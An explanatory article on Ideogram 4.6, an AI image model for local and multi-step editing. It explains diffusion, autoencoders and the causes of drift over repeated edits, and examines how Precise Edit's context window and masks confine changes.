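# Ideogram 4.6: an image model for repeated, local edits

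## What is Ideogram 4.6?

Ideogram 4.6 is an AI model that makes images from written descriptions and edits existing images by following written instructions. The company Ideogram released it on 19 November 2026. It is mainly meant for local editing, in which a user asks for a change to one part of a picture, such as a new colour for a handbag, and the rest should stay the same. The user can then ask for further changes, each starting from the previous result, which is called multi-turn or multi-step editing.

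Ideogram lists the maximum output as 2K or 4K, roughly 2,000 or 4,000 pixels along a side, so a 4K picture has about four times as many pixels as a 2K one. Users choose from four quality modes (Very low, Low, Medium and High), and Very low is limited to 2K. Developers reach the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The API has two endpoints for 4.6, each an address for one kind of task. Generate makes a picture from a prompt and accepts up to five reference images, which show the model a product, a person or a style to follow. Precise Edit changes an existing picture and accepts an optional mask, a black-and-white map that marks which pixels may change.

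### The company and its models

Mohammad Norouzi, William Chan, Chitwan Saharia and Jonathan Ho founded Ideogram in 2022 and released its first model in August 2023. Norouzi, Mu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ideogram Scales Open Image Model with AMD Instinct™ GPU-Powered Inference* that the founders came from Google Brain, a research group at Google. They included lead authors on Imagen, Google's text-to-image system, and on the paper on denoising diffusion probabilistic models, whose approach most later image generators followed. Ideogram specialised in legible lettering, which image models used to garble, and it sells mainly to designers and marketing teams. Its *The open models for visual intelligence* lists Netflix, Adobe and Skechers among its customers. The company's platform offers image and video models from other laboratories as well as its own.

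Ideogram offered image editing before version 4.6. Runware's reseller page *Ideogram 3.0 Edit* describes a May 2025 model that regenerated the region of an image a user had masked, for instance to correct a line of text.

Ideogram 4.0 followed on 3 June 2026. It was the company's first open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters, though The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* notes that commercial use requires a paid licence. The model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Ideogram 4* (2026), lists 9.3 billion parameters and a maximum native resolution of 2K. The downloadable version only makes new pictures, but WavespeedAI's *Ideogram Ai Ideogram V4 Edit* offers a hosted version of 4.0 that transforms an uploaded image according to a written instruction.

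Ideogram made editing the focus of Ideogram 4.5, released on 30 September. According to gen-ai.news' *Ideogram says its new model can edit part of an image* (2026), the aim was to change one part of an image without inadvertently altering the rest, at a native resolution of 2K. Runway, Pika and Leonardo AI, which make video and image tools, were early partners. Ideogram 4.6 was released seven weeks after 4.5.

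Ideogram 4.6 is more a refinement of 4.5 than a new kind of product. The clearest change is the maximum output resolution, which rises from 2K to 4K. AlternativeTo's *Ideogram 4.6 brings multi-step image edits up to 4K* (2026) also lists the Generate and Precise Edit endpoints as additions. They are new for the 4.6 model, but Ideogram's *The Precise Edit Upgrade* describes Precise Edit as already available with 4.5, in the browser and through the API. Precise Edit could already handle images of up to 8K by editing a smaller rectangle within them, called the context window. Ideogram also claims that 4.6 gives better results over a series of edits, based on a preference score slightly above 4.5's.

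### How a diffusion model makes an image

A search for the architecture or training of Ideogram 4.5 and 4.6 returns only documents on 4.0, and the newer models may not share its design. Ideogram 4.0 is still a good example of how such systems work, because Ideogram has published the model's code and *Pipeline*, a document that explains each component.

Ideogram 4.0 is a diffusion model: it makes an image by removing noise step by step, with a text to guide it. It uses a variant that researchers call flow matching. Write *t* for the noise level, with 1 for pure noise and 0 for a clean image. In the usual training recipe, the developers take an image *x* and some random noise *ε* and mix them:

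z(t) = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

As *t* rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the image to the noise, at the constant velocity *ε* − *x*. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and a caption, and learns to predict that velocity. To make a new picture, the program draws pure noise and follows the predicted velocity *v* backwards, from each noise level *t* to a slightly lower one, *s*:

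z(s) = z(t) + (s − t) · v(z(t), t)

The network needs many steps because its prediction is not exact. If it were, a single step from 1 to 0 would be enough, since *ε* − (*ε* − *x*) leaves *x*. At the start, many pictures fit both the prompt and the noise, and the network's best prediction is an average of them, so one big step would produce a blur. In small steps, the prediction sharpens as the picture takes shape, with the layout coming first and the fine detail last. Hugging Face's *Ideogram 4*, the documentation for a widely used software library, recommends 48 steps.

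Each step needs two predictions, one with the prompt and one without. The program combines them with a weight *w*:

v = w · v(with prompt) + (1 − w) · v(without prompt)

For the first 45 steps *w* is 7, so the program takes seven times the first prediction and subtracts six times the second. This exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, so the picture follows the text more closely. For the last three steps, which refine the detail, *w* drops to 3. Each of the 48 steps needs two predictions, so a picture takes 96 passes through a large network.

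The process is very sensitive to small disturbances. mflux-community's *Ideogram 4*, a conversion of the model for Apple computers, includes a small test of this. Two runs of the original model from the same starting noise gave identical images. The volunteers then stored the model's parameters in a different 8-bit number format, which alters each of them very slightly, and ran it again from the same noise. In a photographic image, 5.9% of the colour values changed by more than a tenth, compared with 29.2% in a poster full of lettering. The volunteers report that the new pictures looked just as good as the old ones. The test used only two captions, so the percentages are only indicative. Such differences are harmless when someone wants a new picture, but they are a fault when someone wants the same picture with one thing changed.

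### The autoencoder

Running these steps on raw pixels would be slow, so most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. A separate pair of networks, called the autoencoder, handles the conversion. The encoder turns the pixels into the latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into pixels.

In Ideogram 4.0, the autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight. The main network then groups the resulting latent into two-by-two blocks, or tokens, each representing a square of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 tokens with 128 numbers each, or 524,288 numbers in total, a sixth of the original 3,145,728 colour values. The decoder cannot recover every pixel exactly from so few numbers, so it produces a close approximation, filling in fine texture based on what images usually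 look like.

A model that makes a picture from text alone uses only the decoder, and nobody can notice this loss because there is no original to compare the picture with. An edit also needs the encoder, which converts the user's picture into a latent that the model can work on.

### The architecture of Ideogram 4.0

The network that predicts the velocity is a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. The model card describes it as "fully single-stream", meaning that text tokens and image tokens form one sequence and pass through the same 34 layers. In every layer, each token can draw on all the others, so a word in the prompt can directly influence any patch of the image, and patches can influence one another. A prompt takes up at most 2,048 tokens, and a square 2K image adds 16,384 more. Each image token carries the row and column of its patch.

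Before the prompt reaches the transformer, a text encoder turns it into numbers. Ideogram uses Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba that can process images as well as text. The encoder's parameters did not change during Ideogram's training. Ideogram joins the internal states of 13 of the encoder's 36 layers. The early layers hold more information about the wording, and the later ones hold more about the meaning. The transformer's 9.3 billion parameters do not include the text encoder's roughly 8 billion.

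The released version of Ideogram 4.0 uses a vision-language model as its encoder, but runs it in text-only mode. mflux-community removed the encoder's vision part from its conversion. Hugging Face's documentation is consistent with this, since the pipeline takes a prompt, an image size and various settings, but no source image.

Ideogram also trained 4.0 on an unusual kind of caption. Every caption is written in JSON, a format for labelled data, and describes everything in the image. It can also give colours and the coordinates of a box around each object. Most people don't write this way, so a language model first expands an ordinary prompt into a JSON caption. The boxes give a designer good control over where things go in a new picture, but they can't replace a mask because they don't protect anything already in the picture.

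### Editing by instruction and filling in a mask

To edit an image, a model needs that image as input along with the text. In a common design, the encoder turns the source image into latent tokens, which join the text tokens and the noisy tokens of the new image in one sequence. The source tokens stay fixed while the model removes noise from the new image's tokens. Developers train such a model on examples that contain a source image, an instruction and the desired result. From these, the model learns to copy most of the source and change only the target region, the part the instruction refers to.

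This design does not force the model to preserve the rest of the image. The instruction identifies the target region only in words, and the model generates a completely new picture, including the parts outside that region. Whether the background stays the same depends on how well the network has learned to copy it. This is the weakness gen-ai.news was describing when it said that diffusion models tend to reinterpret the entire image.

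Inpainting fills in a region that the user marks with a mask. The program removes noise as usual, but after every step it overwrites the latent outside the mask with the source image, mixed with the right amount of noise for that step. The new content forms within fixed surroundings and tends to fit them.

The amount of noise matters, as users noted when they discussed how to edit images with the open weights of 4.0. In *a question*, a thread on the model's download page, one user passed on a chatbot's suggestion to encode a reference image and paste it into the starting noise. Another objected that the network expects pure noise at that stage, not a clean patch, and proposed the step-by-step overwriting instead. Even then, the second user would not count on it to preserve the shapes of objects unless the model had been trained in editing. Neither reported trying either method, but the objection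 follows from how flow matching works. A model that has only ever started from pure noise has had no practice with half-finished pictures in which one part is already settled.

A mask gives the edit a firm boundary, but somebody has to draw it, and it blocks related changes outside the line, such as erasing the shadow of a removed object. Plain inpainting also discards whatever was inside the mask. That works for replacing a handbag with a different one, but not for one of Ideogram's own examples, which changes a pale blue handbag to burgundy while keeping the same leather texture and lighting, because the model needs the original handbag as input. An instruction editor has that input but no boundary. Precise Edit accepts an instruction and a mask together, and the mask remains optional in 4.6.

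## Why do image models damage a picture when they edit it again and again?

Most editing models redraw the whole picture for every edit. The parts nobody asked to change, called the non-target region, come out as a close but inexact copy of the original. The next edit starts from that copy and adds its own errors. Researchers call this buildup of unrequested changes drift, and it is easy to miss at first. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *FreqEdit* that leading open models of 2025 held up for about five edits in a row, but that their pictures had badly deteriorated by the tenth.

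### What can change in a single edit

Suppose a user has a photograph of a woman in a street and wants to change her pale blue handbag to burgundy. The street should stay the same, but the autoencoder alone removes some of its fine texture.

Almog, Shamir and Fried (2025), in *REED-VAE*, measured this loss on its own by running 179 images repeatedly through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an early open image model, without editing them. The root-mean-square error (an average that gives large errors more weight) was about 14 grey levels after five cycles and about 47 after 25, on a 256-level scale from black to white. In one example, a tiger's fur lost detail, its features turned into blobs and the colours shifted towards blue.

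The same team then retrained the decoder so that pictures would survive many cycles, and put it into existing editors. In MagicBrush, an instruction editor, the new decoder cut the mean squared error after 25 edits by almost two-thirds. The editor and the instructions were the same in both runs, so the old autoencoder must have caused a good part of the damage. Newer models should do less of this damage because their autoencoders compress pictures less. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder keeps one number for every 48 colour values, while Ideogram 4.0's keeps one for every six.

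The transformer also adds errors, because it redraws the street along with the handbag and makes a small prediction error at each step. Image tokens influence one another, so new colours in the handbag can also slightly alter the pavement. *I2E* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-attention coupling and lists it, along with the lossy autoencoder, as a reason why such models can't change one place and leave the rest exactly as it was.

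These errors are partly systematic. Where the source gives the network too little information, the network fills in what was common in its training pictures, so an unusual brick wall becomes a little more like an average one. *Agent Banana* (2026) calls this effect "Prior-Induced Editing Drift", where the prior is a model's built-in expectation of what images look like. Over several turns, regions that should have stayed the same move towards the model's usual textures and style. Each picture may still look realistic on its own, and one similarity score even rose as the drift occurred.

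### What happens when the output goes back in

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates drift with a manga page drawn by Nano Banana, a Google image model. The page began as an empty outline of four panels, and the model filled one panel per turn. In order, the panels show a girl with round glasses holding a brass key outside an antique shop, the girl pushing the door open, a close-up of her surprised face, and a floating mechanical bird. Each instruction after the first named a single empty panel, so every pixel in the finished panels should have stayed the same.

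Faint noise, like that in a heavily compressed JPEG, appeared in the second turn and grew with each further turn, most visibly in flat shaded areas and near sharp edges. Lettering and small symbols blurred or changed, and the line weight, shading and alignment of the panels shifted slightly. By the third turn, the girl in the first panel had a different facial expression, although the instruction concerned only the panel below her.

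Wu and colleagues attribute the damage to repeated encoding and decoding, which could plausibly cause the noise and blurred lettering. But a new facial expression is a change of content, which the regeneration of the whole page explains better. Outsiders can't check either explanation because Nano Banana is a closed model, and the evidence is a single page judged by eye. The problem does affect more than one product. *MTEdit* (2026) found that most of the models it compared, including closed ones, lost more visual quality as a session of eight edits went on.

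Drift can also make later instructions fail. In another test, Wu and colleagues gave Nano Banana a picture of a cat beside a table and told it to double the cat's size, then add a mouse, and finally restore the cat to its original size. When the model added the mouse, it also shrank the cat and changed its gaze. At the last instruction, it made the cat larger instead of smaller and removed the mouse. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model was working only from the latest picture, which no longer showed how big the cat had been at the start. That would explain the wrong size, but not the missing mouse.

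### FreqEdit and the loss of fine detail

Engineers often describe an image by its frequencies. Low frequencies are the broad areas of colour and light that make up the layout, and high frequencies are the fine detail, such as edges, hair, skin pores and the weave of a fabric. Liao and colleagues argue that models damage pictures mainly because they lose a little high-frequency detail in every edit.

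Liao and colleagues studied FLUX.1 Kontext, from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. In long sessions, bodies and faces lost their shape, edges became too sharp, and skin turned smooth or blotchy. To test their explanation, they altered the fine detail of a source image once, before the first edit, by either smoothing its textures or exaggerating its edges. Both changes made the pictures deteriorate much faster, with deformed bodies as early as the third edit.

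One explanation is that the network can't yet predict fine detail in the early, noisy steps. If the input image has already lost some detail, the network relies more on its training, and the subject drifts towards a typical one, with a frontal pose and a face of average size. The next edit starts from this more typical picture.

FreqEdit, the remedy, feeds detail from the input image back in during these early steps, without any retraining. Write *x* for the latent of the input image and z(t) for the half-finished picture at noise level *t*. The velocity that leads straight back to the input is

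v(ref) = (z(t) − x) / t

Following it all the way from *t* to 0 would simply reproduce *x*. FreqEdit takes only the fine detail from this reference velocity. It uses a wavelet transform, a standard way of separating an image into coarse and fine parts, to split both the reference velocity and the model's own editing velocity. The coarse part, which carries layout and colour, comes from the editing velocity alone. For the detail *d*, FreqEdit calculates

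d = d(edit) + α · (d(ref) − d(edit))

With α at 0 the edit goes ahead unchanged, and with α at 1 the detail comes entirely from the reference. Larger values overshoot.

The value of α has to vary across the picture, because strong injection everywhere would block the edit. It is high where the two velocities nearly agree, since the model is probably just copying there, and zero where they differ most, since the model is making the requested change there. The formula is α = α₀ · (e^(γm) − 1), where *m* runs from 0 at the point of greatest disagreement to 1 at the point of least. With the settings for FLUX.1 Kontext (α₀ = 1.6 and γ = 2), α reaches about 10, which is far beyond plain copying.

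Such a strong push can leave traces of the old picture in places that should change, such as when an instruction moves a person's hands. Every four steps, FreqEdit therefore adds back the accumulated difference between the editing velocity and the corrected one, which puts the picture where the editing velocities alone would have taken it. The correction still affects the result because the network predicted those velocities from half-finished pictures that contained the extra detail.

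All of this happens in the first 30% of the 28 steps. FLUX.1 Kontext also accumulates noise from edit to edit, so for that model FreqEdit blends in another velocity during the last 30%, at a weight of 0.3. The network predicts this velocity from the first image of the session.

Liao and colleagues tested the method on 70 images, half photographs and half generated. For each image, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten successive instructions. The table gives averages over the ten edits. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, in this case each result and the original. Identical images score 0. The human score, which runs from 3 to 9, comes from people who ranked the methods.

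| Model | LPIPS (lower is closer) | Instruction following | Consistency | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.566 | 0.809 | 0.767 | 5.18 |
| Qwen-Image with FreqEdit | 0.374 | 0.784 | 0.807 | 7.39 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.542 | 0.803 | 0.762 | 4.92 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext with FreqEdit | 0.418 | 0.790 | 0.798 | 6.91 |
| Nano Banana | 0.472 | 0.835 | 0.806 | 7.27 |

Both models stayed much closer to the source and followed instructions only slightly less well. With FreqEdit, human judges ranked Qwen-Image marginally ahead of Nano Banana. The LPIPS figures are useful only for comparison, because many instructions asked for a new background or style, and even a perfect editor would have moved away from the source. A method can also get a good LPIPS score by changing little. One rival, MTC, had an LPIPS of 0.449, better than either model without FreqEdit, but scored only 0.554 for following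 instructions. The human ranking is better evidence because the judges considered both closeness to the source and how well each method followed instructions.

The method needs access to the velocities inside the model, so customers of a closed API can't add it themselves. It works less well when a single edit covers a large area. Because it takes detail from the latest input image, it mostly slows the loss and can't restore what earlier edits destroyed.

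### Drift in colour and tone

Liao and colleagues call the loss of fine detail the main cause of the damage. Their filtering test supports the weaker claim that harming fine detail is enough to speed up the decline. A matching test with slightly altered colours would have shown whether this effect is specific to fine detail.

In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a different diagnosis by testing an editor's two parts, the autoencoder and the transformer, separately. They told two open-weight models, FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3, to leave the picture unchanged, so any change was an error. In one test, they passed images through the autoencoder alone ten times. In the other, they fed the transformer's output straight back into the transformer without decoding it in between. The transformer produced most of the drift at low frequencies, that is, in colour,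 tone and overall structure. The autoencoder's errors were steadier and mattered more for fine detail.

Wang and colleagues' results give a rough breakdown of what causes the drift in FLUX.2. After ten rounds with the complete editor, the average pixel differed from the original by 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the autoencoder between rounds, the difference was 0.105, so about three-quarters of the drift remained. They then stabilised the low frequencies by pulling the mean and spread of each latent channel towards a running average from earlier rounds, which reduced the difference to 0.073. Stabilising the high frequencies in the same way reduced it only to 0.100.

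This correction can also work from outside a closed model, using a separate autoencoder between edits. It reduced the difference from 0.217 to 0.138 for Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.0, but only from 0.183 to 0.168 for ByteDance's Seedream 4.0. But it also slightly weakens large changes that the user wants, such as turning a black image white.

The two diagnoses can be reconciled because the teams focused on different kinds of damage. Wang and colleagues measured how much pixels changed when no change was requested, and a colour cast over the whole picture strongly affects that measure. Liao and colleagues were mainly concerned with deformed bodies and faces in real editing sessions. When they injected low frequencies instead of high ones, the deformations remained and the edits often failed. A model can therefore drift in both ways at once, and a remedy for one may do little for the other. Both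 teams trace most of the damage to regenerating the image, so a better autoencoder would help but would not be enough.

### How fast do the errors add up?

Yu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that drift is bound to grow. They write each new picture as the previous one plus an error, *ε*, that affects the whole image. After *N* edits, the deviation from the original is then roughly the sum of all the errors. From this they conclude that the expected size of the total deviation is at least the sum of the expected sizes of the individual errors:

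E‖x(N) − x(0)‖ ≥ E‖ε(1)‖ + … + E‖ε(N)‖

By the triangle inequality, the total drift is at most the sum of the sizes of the individual errors. This sets an upper limit on drift but no minimum, so the argument doesn't prove that drift must grow. If one edit makes a pixel two levels brighter and the next makes it two levels darker, the sizes of the errors add up to four, but the pixel returns to its original value. The drift equals the sum only if all the errors point in the same direction.

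Whether it grows, and how fast, depends on how the errors relate to one another. A simple model makes this clear. Take one pixel in the non-target region, and suppose that every edit changes it by a constant bias *b* plus a random error. The random errors average zero, have a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*, and are independent of one another. After *N* edits, the deviation is

D = N·b + (sum of N random errors)

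To find its typical size, square it and take the average. The bias contributes N²b². The random errors contribute N·s², because for independent errors the average squares simply add up. The cross term vanishes, because the random errors average zero. This leaves

root-mean-square deviation = √(N·s² + N²·b²)

Suppose that *s* is 1 grey level and *b* is half a level. After ten edits, the deviation is √(10 + 25) = √35, or about 5.9 levels. Each edit on its own has a root-mean-square error of √1.25, or about 1.12 levels, so the ten errors sum to 11.2 levels. This sum is the maximum possible deviation, not the minimum, as Yu and colleagues' inequality would have it.

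| Edits | Random error alone | Bias alone | Both together | Share of bias in the squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 71% |
| 25 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 86% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 96% |

In a single edit, the bias is only half the size of the random error and hard to notice. But random errors partly cancel out, so their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, while the bias grows in proportion to it. The two are equal after *N* = s²/b² edits, which is four in this example. In long sessions, the bias accounts for almost all of the error. A developer who wants a model to survive many edits should look first for small errors that always go in the same direction, such as a slight warming of the colours or a constant pull towards smoother skin. Liao and colleagues saw a similar problem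 in Nano Banana, which kept its subjects consistent but shifted the colours of the whole picture from edit to edit.

Almog and colleagues' autoencoder test provides a check on the formula. Between 5 and 25 cycles, the mean squared error grew to about 11 times its earlier value, from 0.0031 to 0.034 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random errors alone would have multiplied it by 5, and a constant bias alone by 25. With *s* and *b* fitted to these two measurements, the formula predicts an error of 0.0149 after 15 cycles, and the measured value was 0.0126. That is reasonably close for such a simple model, though three measurements are a weak test.

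The formula does not account for the fact that each edit works on a picture already altered by earlier edits. The model may make the existing damage worse or partly correct it. Multiplying the existing deviation by a factor *a* before adding each new error includes this effect. With a bias of half a level and no random error, ten edits produce a deviation of 5 levels if *a* is 1. If *a* is 0.9, the deviation is 3.3 levels after ten edits and never exceeds 5, however long the session lasts. If *a* is 1.1, the deviation is 8 levels after ten edits, and after 50 the calculated deviation exceeds the entire range from black to white.

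There is evidence for both amplification and damping. In Liao and colleagues' filtering test, a single disturbance at the start made all the later edits worse, which suggests amplification. Wang and colleagues found some damping, since passing the picture through the autoencoder between rounds sometimes kept its colours more stable than skipping that step. The factor probably differs between models, kinds of damage and even parts of a picture, so nobody can predict the state of a picture after 20 edits from the quality of the first edit.

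Yu and colleagues' experiments support their conclusion better than their inequality does. Over four rounds of editing, pixel differences rose steadily with conventional editors but stayed almost constant with their own system, I2E. I2E cuts a picture into separate objects and moves or edits them one at a time, so it doesn't have to redraw everything. Redrawing the whole picture is not always worse in a single edit, though. On the team's own benchmark, the conventional editor Step1X-Edit changed the unedited regions less than I2E did, with an LPIPS of 0.035 against 0.075. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the tool I2E uses to repair the background.

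The amount of damage also depends on the kind of edit. *ACEdit* (2026) found that existing models can maintain their quality when the edits keep replacing both the subject and the background, presumably because this removes the damaged parts too. Repeated small corrections to the same photograph are harder, because the model has to preserve most of the picture each time.

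## How does Precise Edit confine a change, and what does it cost?

Precise Edit's strongest protection is the context window, a rectangle the user can set for the model to work in. Ideogram's software copies everything outside the rectangle from the original file, so the model can't damage those pixels. The model still redraws the picture inside the rectangle, so drift can build up there.

### From request to result

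Every Precise Edit request contains a source image and a written instruction. The user can add a mask, a context window or both. The context window, which Ideogram presented in October, is a field of four numbers that give the left, top, right and bottom edges of a rectangle in pixels.

The software takes this rectangle from the photo without shrinking it, the model edits it, and the software puts the result back in the same place. Each pixel of the returned image therefore has one of two origins:

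inside the window: result = edited pixel

outside the window: result = source pixel

The second line does not use an encoder, transformer or decoder, so none of them can introduce an error. Ordinary inpainting restores the source only in the latent, so the decoder can still introduce errors when it converts the latent to pixels.

Users of other image editors can get the same protection by cropping out the part they want to change, editing the crop and pasting it back. Ideogram offers the window as a replacement for this routine, which can leave visible borders and colour shifts. The model's quality shows inside the rectangle and along its edge, where new content meets old. An untouched background is not evidence of a better model, because cropping by hand also preserves it.

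Ideogram used to require a mask. Users of version 3.0's edit endpoint had to supply a black-and-white image the same size as the source, with black marking the area to change.

### The handbag example

Ideogram demonstrates the window by changing a pale blue handbag to burgundy in a campaign photo. The photo measures 4,016 by 6,016 pixels, or 24.2 megapixels, and the window's coordinates are 2538,2038,3562,3062.

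It is 3,562 − 2,538 = 1,024 pixels wide and 3,062 − 2,038 = 1,024 pixels high, so it contains 1,048,576 of the photo's 24,160,256 pixels, or about 4.3%. The software copies the other 95.7%, and the returned file has the same dimensions as the source.

Ideogram sent a mask with the window, and the mask limits the change within the square. With the window alone, anything else in the square, such as a sleeve or a piece of the background, could change along with the handbag.

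The window also helps with fine detail. According to Ideogram's October description, 4.5 scaled a 4K picture down and returned it at 2K when the user set no window. Shrinking the handbag photo to the pixel count of a 2,048 by 2,048 image would reduce the square around the handbag from 1,024 to about 427 pixels a side. If each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, as in Ideogram 4.0, the square would get about 710 tokens instead of 4,096. The model would have far less information about the grain of the leather and would fill in the missing detail with a typical leather texture.

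Ideogram demonstrates this on a photo of a man in a brown cap whose woven label has garbled lettering. The model was asked to repair the label and given a second photo showing the real one. The letters were still garbled after an edit without a window, but were legible after an edit with one, and the picture kept its 4K resolution. This is a single example chosen by the seller, but simple arithmetic makes the result plausible. If an autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a letter 32 pixels high takes up four rows in the latent, but only two if the picture is first reduced to half its width and height.

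### Copying and learned restraint

Software can copy the original background into the edited image after the model has finished, which keeps the background exactly the same every time. An instruction editor instead learns in training to leave the background unchanged, but how well it does this varies with the picture and the instruction, and a model that usually succeeds can still fail on the next photo.

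With a window, copying protects everything outside the rectangle. Without one, the protection is less clear. Ideogram's *API Overview* says that in 4.5 the software copies any pixels the edit "doesn't touch" exactly from the source, and it does not make this depend on a window. But the pixels that count as touched still have to be identified somehow. If the model darkens the pavement while recolouring the handbag, it has touched the pavement, and the promise then covers only the areas the model left unchanged anyway.

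Such copying could still be useful. For example, if the software restored the source wherever the model's output differed from it by less than three grey levels, a wall that had drifted by two levels would return to its exact original value, so small errors could not add up from one edit to the next. A wall that had drifted by ten levels would count as part of the edit and stay that way. The method would also erase any faint change that belongs to the edit, such as the soft outer part of a new shadow. Whether Ideogram uses a threshold of this kind is unknown, but any automatic method needs a rule for deciding which differences to keep.

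A mask removes most of this uncertainty because the user draws the boundary of the edit. Ideogram recommends using one to limit an edit to a single area. A mask or a window is worth the extra effort for a customer who has to be sure that a face or a logo stays the same, even if the model gets it right nine times out of ten without one.

Ideogram's statements about output size also seem to conflict for pictures larger than 2K. The *API Overview* states that the result keeps the source's width and height, but according to the October description, an unwindowed 4K picture comes back at 2K. Ideogram may have changed the behaviour between the two, or it may enlarge the result at the end, which would restore the dimensions but not the lost detail.

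### Several edits in the same window

Copying changes how drift adds up, because a pixel suffers only from the edits whose window included it.

The table shows how much this matters over ten edits of the handbag photo, either all with windows of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels or all without windows. It uses the simple drift model from the previous section, with a random error of one grey level per edit and a constant bias of half a level. The figures cover only unrequested changes, with no mask protecting anything inside a window.

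| Ten edits | Error where it is worst (grey levels) | Error over the whole photo (grey levels) | Share of photo copied throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No window, whole photo redrawn | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0% |
| Ten windows that don't overlap | 1.1 | 0.7 | 57% |
| The same window ten times | 5.9 | 1.2 | 96% |

Ten edits in ten different places do little harm because the model redraws each place only once. But if all ten are to the same handbag, they damage it as much as ten edits without a window. The damage to the handbag, which is the part the customer cares about, is easy to overlook because the average over the whole photo is only 1.2 levels.

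A user can avoid some of this by combining changes. Asking for a burgundy handbag with a gold clasp in one instruction takes one pass through the model, whereas asking for the color and the clasp separately takes two. It also helps to keep the original file. If the image looks degraded by the fifth version, the user can go back to the original and ask for all the accepted changes at once.

Drift inside the window also makes the border harder to hide. In the example, the bias alone shifts the inside by five levels after ten edits, while the outside stays exactly where it was. On a patterned fabric nobody would notice, but on a plain wall a step of five levels along a straight line can be visible. A common remedy is to blend the two versions near the edge:

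result = m · edited pixel + (1 − m) · source pixel

Here *m* falls gradually from 1 well inside the window to 0 at its edge. If the blend is 50 pixels wide, a step of five levels becomes a slope of one level every ten pixels, which is very hard to see. Ideogram promises no seam and no colour mismatch. Blending can achieve that for small differences, though it only hides the drift.

### Changes that should reach beyond the window

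Like a mask, a context window prevents related changes outside it. If the handbag is reflected in a shop window outside the rectangle, the reflection stays pale blue. A fire lit in a fireplace should cast a warm glow across the floor, but the glow stops at the rectangle's border.

Recolouring a handbag suits Precise Edit because a change of colour has little effect on the surroundings. Changes to the light are the hardest, since a new lamp can alter every surface in a room. An editor that redraws the whole picture has an advantage with these edits because it can change the background as well.

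A larger window can take in the reflection or the glow as well, but it exposes more of the picture to the model. A window of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, about the largest that Ideogram allows with 4.5, covers 17% of the handbag photo instead of 4.3%. A mask can restore some of the protection if the user marks both the object and its reflection.

In a very large picture, an edit may not fit in even the largest window. Ideogram's demonstration film edits a 66-megapixel photo of a living room. A 2K window covers about 6% of it, enough for a fireplace or a sofa. Repainting every wall could take up to 16 separate edits, one per window, and the colour would have to match across all of them. It is simpler to edit a smaller copy of the whole photo and accept the loss of resolution.

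The window also limits how much of the scene the model can use as context. If it contains only a lampshade, it doesn't show where the daylight in the rest of the room comes from. A somewhat larger window with a tight mask should work better than a tight window, because it gives the model more of the scene to match without letting it change a larger area.

### Does the file format alter the copied pixels?

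Copied pixels stay exact only if the returned file is in a lossless format, such as PNG or WebP in its lossless mode (WebP also has a lossy one). JPEG divides a picture into small blocks, converts each block into frequencies and rounds the results, which saves a lot of space but slightly changes pixels all over the picture. If the software copied 95.7% of the handbag photo perfectly and then saved it as a JPEG, few parts of the background would be exactly as sent.

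In the app, the download format depends partly on the user's plan. The help pages that Ideogram published in July, before 4.5, list JPEG, PNG and WebP, and advise using the download menu rather than the browser's right-click menu to control the file type and size. According to Ideogram's *Plans & pricing*, PNG and WebP downloads need a paid plan or purchased credits. A user without either should therefore expect to download the picture as a JPEG, with some recompression of the whole image.

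The evidence for the API is indirect. Picsart, a design platform that resells Ideogram's models, shows a JPEG in its sample response for Ideogram 4.0's Generate endpoint, but Precise Edit may return a different format. Ideogram's promise to return pixels outside the edit exactly as sent can hold only in a lossless file, so developers who depend on it should check the type of file they receive.

Uploads can cause the same problem. The 3.0 edit endpoint accepted source images of at most 10 MB. The handbag photo contains about 72 MB of raw colour values, and lossless compression seldom shrinks a detailed photograph to a seventh of its size. If a similar limit applied to Precise Edit, a user would have to compress the picture again before each edit.

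Recompression does less harm than redrawing. A JPEG saved repeatedly with the same settings changes little after the first save, because most of its values are already rounded. The losses are larger if someone changes the quality setting or crops the picture between saves, since cropping shifts the compression blocks. Keeping the working file in PNG and exporting a JPEG only at the end avoids these larger losses.

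### Does the window work with 4.6?

Ideogram documented the context window for 4.5. For 4.6, it lists an optional mask under local edits but no window. The newer endpoint may well accept the window field, since it has the same name and purpose as the old endpoint, but this is unconfirmed. A developer can test it for a few cents by sending a large photo with a window and checking whether the area outside the window comes back unchanged.

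The 8K maximum for Ideogram 4.5 and the 4K maximum for 4.6 measure different things. In 4.5, the full picture can be up to 8K, but the model edits only a window of at most 2K within it. In 4.6, the model can output a picture of up to 4K. An 8K picture edited through a 2K window therefore requires less of the model than a 4K picture without a window.

The larger output makes 4.6 most useful for pictures between 2K and 4K in which the change affects a large area, such as a new floor throughout a room. The user no longer has to choose between editing a small window and getting a result at half the width and height. The larger output helps less when changing a handbag in a 24-megapixel photo. The photo is bigger than 4K, so the model would probably still have to shrink it to edit the whole picture.

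### Generate and the quality modes

Generate can use reference images to show the customer's handbag in a new scene, but there is no original background to preserve. Precise Edit is for someone who wants the same photo with a different handbag. With 4.5, developers can write Generate's prompt as ordinary text or structured JSON.

An endpoint's address includes the model's name, so a developer moving from 4.5 to 4.6 has to change the address and should check that the new endpoint accepts the same fields.

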